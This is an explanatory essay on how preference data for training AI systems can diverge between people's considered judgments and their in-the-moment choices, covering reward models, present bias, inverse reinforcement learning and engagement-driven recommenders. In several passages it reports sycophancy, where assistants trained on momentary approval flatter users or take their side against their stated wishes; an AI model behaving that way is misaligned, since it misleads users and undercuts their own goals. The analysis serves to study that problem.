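# Aspirational Evaluations and In-the-Moment Behavior in Preference Data for AI

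## Judgments and behavior as two sources of preference data

Preference data are records of what people want, and developers use them to train AI systems such as chat assistants, recommender systems and robots. The data come from two sources, aspirational evaluations and in-the-moment behavior. An aspirational evaluation is a person's judgment, made outside the moment of choice, of how they wish to act or be served. In-the-moment behavior is what the person does, clicks or approves while the temptation or emotion is present. The two often disagree, and a system trained on one can perform poorly when judged by the other.

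A user might write in her assistant's settings on Monday that she wants candid advice, even when it is unwelcome. On Friday night, after a quarrel with her sister, she might tell the assistant what happened, get a reply that takes her side throughout, and give it a thumbs-up. She would be sincere both times. The company that runs the assistant would then have a request for candor and a positive rating for a reply that sided with her, and it would have to train one assistant on both.

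### How a system learns from such records

Reward learning means inferring a numerical score from human data. Developers then train an AI system to raise that score. They do this because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The reward model is the predictor that assigns the score to an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to human ratings or comparisons, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

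A comparison is a judgment that one of two outputs or behaviors is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without access to the true score of their task. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and marked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices while the agent trained on the latest version of that function. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviors such as a backflip. With language models, people compare two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. The core intuition for why this works, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that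 telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, from which a system infers what the person wants. A commuter's ordinary driving can serve as a demonstration if the system assumes that she drives the way she would like to be driven. Demonstrations can also mislead when the person lacks the skill to do what she wants. For example, Christiano and colleagues' raters could recognize a backflip by a robot that they could not have controlled themselves. The woman with the assistant doesn't have this problem, because she can tell candor from flattery.

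Engagement signals are measures of use, such as clicks, viewing time, session length or return visits. The platform takes what users do as evidence of what they want, without asking them. Economists call this inference revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, even though the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it away.

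The same mathematical method can handle many of these records, even though they look quite different. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. The set has two members in a comparison and includes every course of action open to the person in a demonstration. The learner then infers which reward would make the observed choice likely. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this method to six types of feedback, including numerical ratings, corrections and descriptions. The drawback is that the method treats all of them as evidence about the same underlying reward.

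### The standard choice rule

For comparisons the usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of reply A and $r(B)$ for the score of reply B. The probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A's score is one point higher and about 88 percent if it is two points higher. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimize $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. Lambert notes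 that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The rule assumes that a person has one stable set of preferences. It allows for error, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for more by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. But such errors scatter around a fixed ranking, so the rule cannot represent a person whose ranking changes on certain evenings. Christiano and colleagues' version also ignores when something good happens within a clip. They say in a footnote that this could be read as modeling a human who is indifferent to timing, and that it would also be reasonable to infer the person's own discounting. Timing matters little in a two-second clip, but it may matter a good deal over a week if the person has present bias and gives extra weight to whatever happens now.

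Suppose, for illustration, that on calm days the woman's scores favor the candid reply by two points, so that she picks it 88 percent of the time, and that after quarrels they favor the flattering reply by the same margin. If a learner pools equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, with nothing to distinguish them, she picks candor in half the pool. The learner fits a difference of zero, as if she had no preference. If the pool has three comparisons made after quarrels for every calm one, she picks candor in about 31 percent of it, and the learner fits a difference of about 0.8 points in favor of flattery, a mild preference that she has neither on calm days nor after quarrels.

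Information about the user's situation can help a reward model predict approval, but better predictions don't settle whether developers should train an assistant to seek that approval. A reward model for a chat assistant scores a reply together with the prompt, and on Friday the prompt includes the quarrel. The model can therefore learn that people fresh from a quarrel approve of replies that take their side, and this prediction may be correct. But when developers train the assistant to raise the score, it will side with whoever has just had a quarrel, which the woman asked it on Monday not to do. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

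Textbooks acknowledge the rule's limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and denies that it makes human values "literally scalar or logistic". Lambert calls it an approximation that often works well in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more critical of pooling. It argues that a score fitted to many evaluators' comparisons reflects how the developers sampled and weighted them, not a neutral "human preference". The survey focuses mainly on differences between people but also mentions differences between contexts. The invented numbers above show the same problem within one person, since whoever chooses how many Fridays go into the data also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much weight Friday gets.

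### Four things that differ between Monday and Friday

Monday and Friday differ in how soon the consequences arrive. On Monday, any advice is still days away. On Friday, the comfort is immediate, and any harm it does, such as a worse quarrel on Sunday, comes later. If this delay explains why her preference changes, she will prefer candor for any reply that is still days away and comfort for any reply due now, even when she is calm.

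Her emotional state differs too. People who are calm often fail to predict how they will act when they feel strong emotion, and vice versa. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. If emotion is the cause, her ratings will change with her mood and change back once it passes, and she will predict them wrongly when she is calm.

Social desirability bias may also explain why judgments and behavior differ. A person may write a standing instruction partly to look good to others or to herself, while a thumbs-up she gives at midnight has hardly any audience. If the audience causes the difference, her answers under her own name will differ from what she answers or does unobserved, regardless of the time or her mood.

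Finally, she knows different things on the two days. On Monday she doesn't know what the quarrel will be about, and on Friday she knows that but not how it will end. If this difference in knowledge is the cause, her rating of a reply will change when she learns the facts and will stay changed.

Some of these differences are a bigger problem for the choice rule than others. Delay and emotion can change which of the same two replies she chooses. An audience may change only what she reports, and new facts may change only what she expects a reply to lead to, so in those cases she could still have a single stable ranking. The company cannot tell from its two records which of these effects occurred, because everything changed at once between Monday and Friday. Separating them requires a study that varies one factor and holds the others constant.

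The disagreement alone also doesn't show which record should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the patient, forward-looking self as the person's actual ones, and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. That seems fair for potato chips. It is less clear in the woman's case, because her Monday instruction may be partly a pose, and she wrote it without knowing what Friday would be like. Someone who has just been hurt may need an hour of comfort before any candor.

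### Feedback types by their distance from the moment

Developers collect several kinds of feedback between the two extremes. The table lists them in order of time, from before the Friday exchange to after it.

| Feedback type | Who gives it, and when | Form | Distance from the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction given in advance | The user, days or weeks before | Judgment | Far, on the near side of events |
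| Comparison by a third party | A paid rater, who reads the exchange without living it | Judgment | Outside it altogether |
| Thumbs rating | The user, seconds after the reply | Judgment | Almost none |
| Continued use | The user, over the following days and weeks | Behavior | Spread over many later moments |
| Later survey | The user, once some of the results are in | Judgment | Far, with hindsight |

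The thumbs rating is the one most likely to mislead. It takes the form of a judgment, since the user rates a reply good or bad as a survey respondent would. But she gives it in the moment, while she is still thinking about the quarrel and before the advice has had any effect. A developer who classifies thumbs ratings as "what users say they want" and clicks as "what users do" is sorting them by form, but the four differences depend mostly on timing. In one large set of Claude conversations, for instance, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with more potential to lead them away from their own values.

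Third-party raters don't share the user's anger, but they still face some pressures of the moment. Christiano and colleagues' contractors made several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, spending a few seconds on each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, since raters judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong, or a long one because it looks helpful. Lambert adds that a rater's preferences can shift over many consecutive examples, while the fitting procedure assumes that the labels are independent. He also reports that practitioners haven't settled whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the replies, since using a different rater might reduce sycophancy. In the woman's case, a stranger would then rate her Friday exchange, with no stake in the quarrel but no knowledge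 of what she wrote on Monday unless somebody included it.

Continued use is partly a long-term measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. A month of visits gives a user time to discover that advice was bad, but each visit is a separate decision and may reflect only what she wanted at that moment. The post followed an update that had made the model too agreeable, and it promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

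Only the later survey can reflect how things turned out. Hindsight feedback is a rating that a person gives after seeing the outcome or a simulation of it. It has its own weakness, because a person who is asked for a rating is again aware that someone will see the answer.

### Human ratings in training in 2026

AI developers now use synthetic data alongside human ratings. Language models write this data, often from a document that sets out how the model should behave. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, a model compares two replies using a written principle and picks the better one, and developers train on its choices in place of a person's. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

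People still supply preference data for training AI models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names both synthetic text and preference data used during reinforcement learning. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in the training that follows a model's first pass over text, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Lambert reports in the September 2026 version of his book that synthetic text has largely replaced human-written example answers, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not publicly known.

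A constitution is itself an aspirational evaluation, written calmly and in advance, so relying on it moves training toward aspirational evaluations and away from in-the-moment behavior. But the evaluation is the company's, and synthetic rankings can't show whether it agrees with what a particular user wrote in her settings without some record from her. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The claim about human data may well hold for paid raters judging strangers' conversations. It seems less likely to hold for users rating replies about their own quarrels, because their ratings would tend to depart in the same direction from what they asked for on calmer days.

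## Theory: what a reward learner infers from a person with present bias

A person with present bias can approve a plan on Monday and abandon it on Friday just because time has passed. Economists have a model of this behavior that is simple enough to work out by hand what a reward learner would infer from such a person and how wrong that inference would be.

### The quasi-hyperbolic model

Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that each day of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by the same factor, δ, whether the delay starts now or in a year. Someone who discounts this way can be very impatient, but she never drops a plan merely because the time to act on it has arrived.

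Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula with a second factor, β, which shrinks everything that isn't happening now:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u_{t+k}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $u_t$ is how good or bad period $t$ is for the person. Today has a weight of 1, tomorrow βδ and the day after βδ². Seen from today, the day after tomorrow has δ times the weight of tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, that ratio falls to βδ, so the person is less willing to wait than she had planned. Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Laibson applied it to conflicts within one person and called it quasi-hyperbolic, because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people.

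*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. If asked on February 1, almost anyone would choose the seven hours. But when April 1 comes, most people are inclined to put the work off until April 15. Laboratory experiments have also found reversals of this kind.

### Naive and sophisticated people

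People with the same β may differ in whether they predict their own reversals. A naive person expects to stick to her current plan, while a sophisticated person knows that she will want something else when the time comes and plans around it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show how much this matters with a person who has one cinema coupon and four Saturdays to use it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A consistent person who doesn't discount waits for the last film. A naive person with β = 0.5 also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday she compares 8 now with 6.5 for the last film after discounting, so she goes. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees that she would go on the third Saturday. She therefore knows that on the second Saturday she would compare 5 now with 4 for the third film after discounting, and would go then. So on the first Saturday she compares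 3 now with 2.5 for the second film, and uses her coupon on the first and worst film.

A learner that assumed consistency and little discounting would infer that she liked that film best. It would make a smaller mistake about the naive person, who saw the second-best film, so self-knowledge can make behavior a worse guide to what someone wants.

Sophistication can also produce clearer evidence, because only a sophisticated person has a reason to restrict her own later options. A naive one expects to follow her plans anyway. If the woman with the assistant asked for a candor setting that she couldn't switch off at night, her request would suggest she expects to want flattery then but doesn't want to get it. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. They also note that the distinction doesn't affect a single choice between acting now and acting at a fixed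 later date, so the next example applies to both types.

### A worked example

At midnight the same woman can watch one more episode of a series, a temptation with less emotion in it than a quarrel. Watching is worth 10 to her now and −14 tomorrow, when she will be tired, and going to bed is worth 0. In this example, β is 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw his curve, and δ is 1.

At midnight, watching is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, so she watches. If somebody asks her a day ahead, the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future, so watching is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, and she would rather go to bed.

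Suppose a video service fits a reward to her choices with the logistic rule, under which she watches 83 percent of the time when she decides on the spot and 8 percent when she decides in advance. If the service pools the two kinds of data equally, she chooses the episode in about 46 percent of cases, and the service infers a value of about −0.17. If it has nine demonstrations from midnight for every comparison made in advance, she chooses the episode in about 76 percent of cases, and the inferred value is about +1.1. The inferred value becomes positive when on-the-spot choices exceed about 56 percent of the data. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the service more certain of its estimate but does not correct it.

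O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge the episode by her long-run view. They imagine an earlier period in which she has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. Viewed from then, the episode is worth 10 − 14 = −4. They concede that such judgments are problematic in principle, because the person in the model disagrees with herself at different times. But they defend them in cases like this one, where a single self favors the indulgence and practically all the others oppose it. The woman's advance choices give the episode's value the right sign by this standard but understate the loss, because β scales down all future costs and benefits. This distorts the result when the service mixes advance choices with choices made at midnight, but not when it uses only advance choices, because β then scales every option down by the same proportion.

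How far in advance the service should ask depends on the exact shape of her discounting. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, asking a day ahead works as well as asking a month ahead. Under a true hyperbola, which gives a delay of $t$ days the weight $1/(1+kt)$, a day may not be enough. If $k$ is 2/3, tomorrow again has a weight of 0.6 and her choice at midnight is unchanged, but a day ahead the episode is worth exactly 0 to her. She begins to oppose it only if asked two days ahead. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the psychologist George Ainslie prefers the true hyperbola for a different reason. He argues that quasi-hyperbolic functions cannot easily predict how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it.

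### Different people with the same record

If the service sees only what she does at midnight, it also can't distinguish her from two other kinds of viewer. One is a consistent viewer who recovers more easily and loses only 8.4 to tiredness, so she values the episode at 10 − 8.4 = 1.6. The other loses the full 14 but discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.6 per day, and arrives at the same value. All three watch equally often, and only their advance choices differ.

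| Viewer | Watches when choosing at midnight | Value a day ahead | Watches when choosing a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, cost 14 | 83% | −2.4 | 8% |
| Consistent, cost 8.4 | 83% | 1.6 | 83% |
| Consistent but very impatient, cost 14 | 83% | 0.96 | 72% |

An exponential discounter may care less about an episode that is further away, but she never switches from being for it to being against it. Such a switch therefore indicates present bias, provided that the episode itself is the same on both occasions. Autoplay suits the viewer who recovers easily but works against the long-run interest of the viewer with present bias, so the service should treat the two differently.

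### What behavior alone can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general version of the service's task. A learner observes how somebody acts across a series of situations and infers the reward behind the actions. Even if the person is perfectly consistent, her actions don't determine a single reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behavior depends on discounting, reward and beliefs about where each action leads, and without further restrictions many combinations of the three produce the same behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) holds the discount factor and the workings of the environment fixed, but the reward is still determined only up to a "potential", an amount for each situation that can be added when the person arrives and subtracted when she leaves without changing her choices. The ambiguity does little harm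 if a system only recommends actions for the same person in the same setting with the same discounting, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same recommendations.

This reassurance fails for people with present bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example. Someone can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefit, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30, and she discounts by $1/(1+t)$. At the outset the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she prefers to go home. A naive person therefore buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated one doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also consider a "resolute" person, who keeps to her initial ranking and exercises.

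They then prove what a learner could recover from unlimited data if it knew exactly how the person discounts and which of these types she is. For naive and sophisticated people with some random noise in their choices, the learner can recover the reward up to a modified kind of potential. This may not determine what a more patient person should do. In nearly any environment of the kind they study, every true reward has an alternative that produces identical behavior but makes a different course of action best under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the observed person gives to the next period. That weight is 0.6 for the woman with the series, so a service designed to give her tomorrow full weight could not learn how to do so from her behavior alone.

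The result is a problem for a natural proposal in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses AI systems with a legal duty of loyalty and care to their users. Benthall and Shekman (2023) suggest that such a system might learn a person's reward by assuming one level of patience and then advise her as if she were more patient. Suppose the service knows that her β is 0.6 but doesn't know the episode's benefit or cost to her. It can infer from her midnight choices only that the benefit minus 0.6 times the cost is 1.6. This fits a benefit of 10 and a cost of 14, but also a benefit of 2.2 and a cost of 1. With full weight on tomorrow, the episode is worth −4 in the first case and +1.2 in the second, so the service has no basis for its advice.

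One advance choice would settle the matter, since 0.6 times the difference between benefit and cost must then equal −2.4. But this works only if the episode has the same benefit and cost whether she chose it yesterday or tonight. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't assume this and let the reward vary freely between situations. Economists who estimate discounting from behavior make similar assumptions, called exclusion restrictions, that some circumstance changes a person's prospects without changing what an option is worth to her now. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) report in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that these restrictions are usually enough in principle to identify β and δ for sophisticated people. In practice the estimates are imprecise, because the restrictions capture preference reversals poorly. That is a reason to ask people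 in advance instead of estimating β from their behavior.

Skalse and Abate's results mostly cover tasks that end after a bounded number of steps, and they don't show whether real people are closer to the naive, the sophisticated or the resolute type.

### Inferring temptation from a person's route

A sequence of actions can show more than a single choice can, because people who expect temptation, or fail to expect it, take odd routes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that uses this. Simulated agents walk across a grid to find lunch, choosing among a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later. Alice, a naive agent, takes the shortest path to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start,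 she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. Beth, a sophisticated agent, takes a longer path to the cafe that avoids the store.

The learner considers many possible agents, each defined by its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, a noise level, a strength of hyperbolic discounting and a type, which can be consistent, naive or sophisticated. For each agent, it multiplies the probability of the observed path by a prior probability that is uniform within set bounds. From Alice's path it infers that either her choices are extremely noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe only somewhat more than the donuts, because she would not have given in if the difference were large.

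In the most informative test, the learner received data on three trips by the same agent. She ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long path. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a 59 percent probability to her preferring the cafe, and that probability rose when they gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability.

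Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. When 120 participants knew the agent had accurate information and had already seen her choose the cafe twice, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Without that background, the 31 people who wrote explanations of Alice's path and the 40 who wrote explanations of Beth's more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or a plain preference for one of the donut stores. The learner's top three explanations were the same as the participants'. In the three-trip test, 54 percent of 50 people thought the agent preferred the cafe.

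That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper's margin of 7 points includes an even split. It does show that people don't simply count choices, since a count would favor donuts two to one. But agreement with human observers cannot show that the learner is right. The agents were invented, so there was no true preference to check against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses. Their learner can also infer as much as it does because it assumes that each restaurant is equally good on every trip and by every route, which rules out many of the reward functions that Skalse and Abate's theorems allow.

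### When knowing the bias helps

A person's bias can make their behavior more informative about their rewards than rational behavior would be, provided the learner knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a form of hyperbolic discounting. They set the rewards themselves, so they could measure how much a learner recovered. In small random environments, seven of the eight departures had at least one strength at which a correctly informed learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

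Their driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges the same way however much she cares about speed, so a learner gains almost nothing from watching her (0.004 units of information, out of a possible 1.39). A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed and merges normally if she doesn't, so watching her yields 0.70 units. The series example works the same way. If the woman were consistent, her choices at midnight and a day ahead would both reveal only the benefit minus the cost. Because she has present bias, a service that knows her β can combine the two choices to work out both numbers, 10 and 14.

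The advantage can disappear if the learner gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough to avoid this, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Suppose the service knows the episode is worth 10 but sees only the midnight choices. If it assumes a β of 0.8, it infers a cost of 10.5 and correctly advises against watching. If it assumes a β of 0.9, it infers a cost of about 9.3 and wrongly advises watching.

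These results come from simulated people whose biases the experimenters chose, and the comparison with rational behavior used the most favorable strength of each bias. The hyperbolic agents are also a loose match for present bias, because their discounting depends on how large a future value is, not how far away it is. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, criticize models of this kind because they cannot represent a given discount function. Their method estimates the parameters of such a function from a person's decisions, but they also tested it only in simulation, on two problems.

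### Other explanations for a reversal

A reversal doesn't have to come from present bias. Schultheis and colleagues describe a theory in which hyperbolic discounting is a sensible response to risk. If a promised reward may vanish at any time, and the person doesn't know how great that risk is, the best weights for future rewards follow a hyperbola. This would explain why people favor early rewards, but it is less useful for explaining why they break plans. If two dated rewards both survive as they draw nearer, their values rise in the same proportion, so the person has no reason to rank them differently.

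The reward itself may also change. A learner could fit the woman's choices perfectly by concluding that she has no bias and that the episode is worth −2.4 to her by day and 1.6 at midnight. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) studies rewards that vary over time and describes the ambiguity they add at every step. It addresses this by preferring explanations in which the reward changes rarely or depends on a few shared features. A preference for rare changes would count against a reward that flips every night and back every morning, but less strongly against one that reverses only once.

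Alternatively, the person may still be learning what is good for her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines how to infer the reward of someone who acts badly at first and improves with experience. It proves that some methods succeed under particular assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. A new viewer might stay up because she doesn't yet know how tired she will be. The service would need records from many nights to distinguish her from a viewer with present bias. Her midnight choices should move toward her long-run interest as she learns, while the choices of a viewer with present bias would stay the same.

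## Theory: when more use of a product means less benefit

The woman who stayed up for one more episode would face a similar choice after every clip on a feed of short videos. The platform would record how long she stayed, and if it treated long sessions as a sign of enjoyment, it would look for clips that made them longer. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model where this search can leave her with no benefit, even though the platform's only goal in the model is to make her happy.

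### Two selves on one feed

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Present bias is one possible reason for the split, but the model doesn't depend on the cause. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

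The reflective self gains $v$ on average from each item while she is interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability $q$. Each item also takes time in which she could have gained $W$ elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content, after snacks that make people want more.

A session therefore has two phases. While she is interested, she watches $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. When her interest ends she would like to leave, but she can't do so until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. If she uses the platform, her expected benefit $S$ and expected session length $T$ are:

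$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She is sophisticated, meaning she knows how her impulsive self behaves, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

### Why the longest sessions leave no benefit

Suppose that $W$ is 1, $v$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9. She then watches 10 items with interest, which gives her a benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

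| Moreishness ($p$) | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | She quits | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes only the session length, which rises steadily to 15 and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this pattern to people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

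They prove that the longest session along such a path always leaves the user with zero benefit. Raising $p$ always lengthens the second phase, so if she has any benefit left, the platform can raise $p$ a little more and get a longer session without driving her away. It can't push her expected benefit below zero, because then she doesn't open the app. In the example, each unwanted item reduces her benefit by 1, so five of them use up a benefit of 5.

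The user's benefit stops at zero only because she accurately predicts her own behavior. A naive user would keep opening the app. At $p = 0.9$ she would watch 19 items, nine of them unwanted, and lose 4 in every session. The platform would see longer and longer sessions, with no sudden departure to alert it to the harm.

### When longer sessions do mean happier users

A platform can also lengthen sessions by holding people's interest for longer. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises from 0.9 to 14/15, the average session again grows from 10 items to 15, but she wants all 15 and her benefit rises from 5 to 7.5. The same average session of 15 items can therefore come with a benefit of either 7.5 or 0.

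Knowing the length of every session wouldn't always be enough either. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, because a session's length doesn't show how many items came from each phase. A user with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$ watches 11 items on average, one of them unwanted. A user with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ also watches 11 on average, but nine are unwanted. The second user would still open the app if each item she wanted was worth at least 5.5 to her.

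Moreish content can be good for the user, because clips that are hard to leave may also be better. If value rises with moreishness, say as $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$, her benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, then falls to zero at a $p$ of about 0.9, where sessions average nearly 19 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to the peak.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than the best content available in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even if she has no impulsive self. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. When $p$ is 0, 20 items worth 1.2 each give a benefit of 4, while 10 items worth 1.5 each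 give 5. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing benefit.

### What surveys and design changes could add

Surveys produce much less data than behavior does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to check whether engagement is a good guide to user benefit and, if it is, optimize using engagement data. If product changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length.

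They also suggest checking whether people report more benefit after longer sessions, but a platform could easily misread the result. In the worked example at $p = 5/6$, their formula gives an average benefit of about −0.9 for sessions of 14 items and about +1.2 for sessions of 30. Very long sessions are more likely to come from lasting interest than from impulse, because $q$ is higher than $p$. The platform might conclude that long sessions are good for people, even though the changes that lengthened its sessions had removed all of the average benefit. Comparing satisfaction between versions of the product avoids this mistake.

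A survey could instead ask how much people want to watch. If the woman wants 10 items and watches 14, the four extra items imply that $p$ is 0.8. But the platform shouldn't simply minimize unwanted viewing. Someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing, and in the example where better clips were also more moreish, the best content left her with one unwanted item per session.

The number of users is informative too, because people with better alternatives leave first. A man whose time is worth 1.2 per item would gain 3 from a session at $p = 0$ but lose 1.8 at $p = 0.8$, so he has left by the time the woman's sessions reach 14 items. A platform that measures only remaining users would see longer sessions and miss his departure.

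Design changes can serve as experiments. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so if many people leave at the break, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which can't be learned from the data alone.

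### Return visits as evidence of benefit

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from benefit by looking at when people come back. They assume that a session that appealed only to impulse may bring a user back soon, while a useful session makes her more likely to return for a long time afterward. Their formula for the rate at which she returns at time $t$ is:

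$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t - t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t - t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is her baseline rate, and the sum runs over her past visits $t'$. Each visit has an impulsive effect of strength $\alpha_1$ and a useful effect of strength $\alpha_2$, and both strengths depend on the content she saw. The impulsive effect fades at rate $\beta_1$ and the useful one at the slower rate $\beta_2$. In most simulations, these rates were 4 and 1. If the two strengths are equal, the impulsive effect is four times as large as the useful one immediately after a visit. One unit of time later, the useful effect is about five times as large as the impulsive one.

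Agarwal and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited data can tell the two effects apart if they fade at different rates and the content varies enough. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, which may not hold for a recommender that adapts to recent visits. In simulations with 1,000 items, recommendations based on the estimated useful effect achieved the highest possible benefit, while those based on engagement achieved little more than half of that, even when impulse and usefulness conflicted only slightly.

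The method needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each, or over a million visits, for a single simulated user. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool the data of similar users. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method's estimates of what the user found useful and what she found moreish were both very poor.

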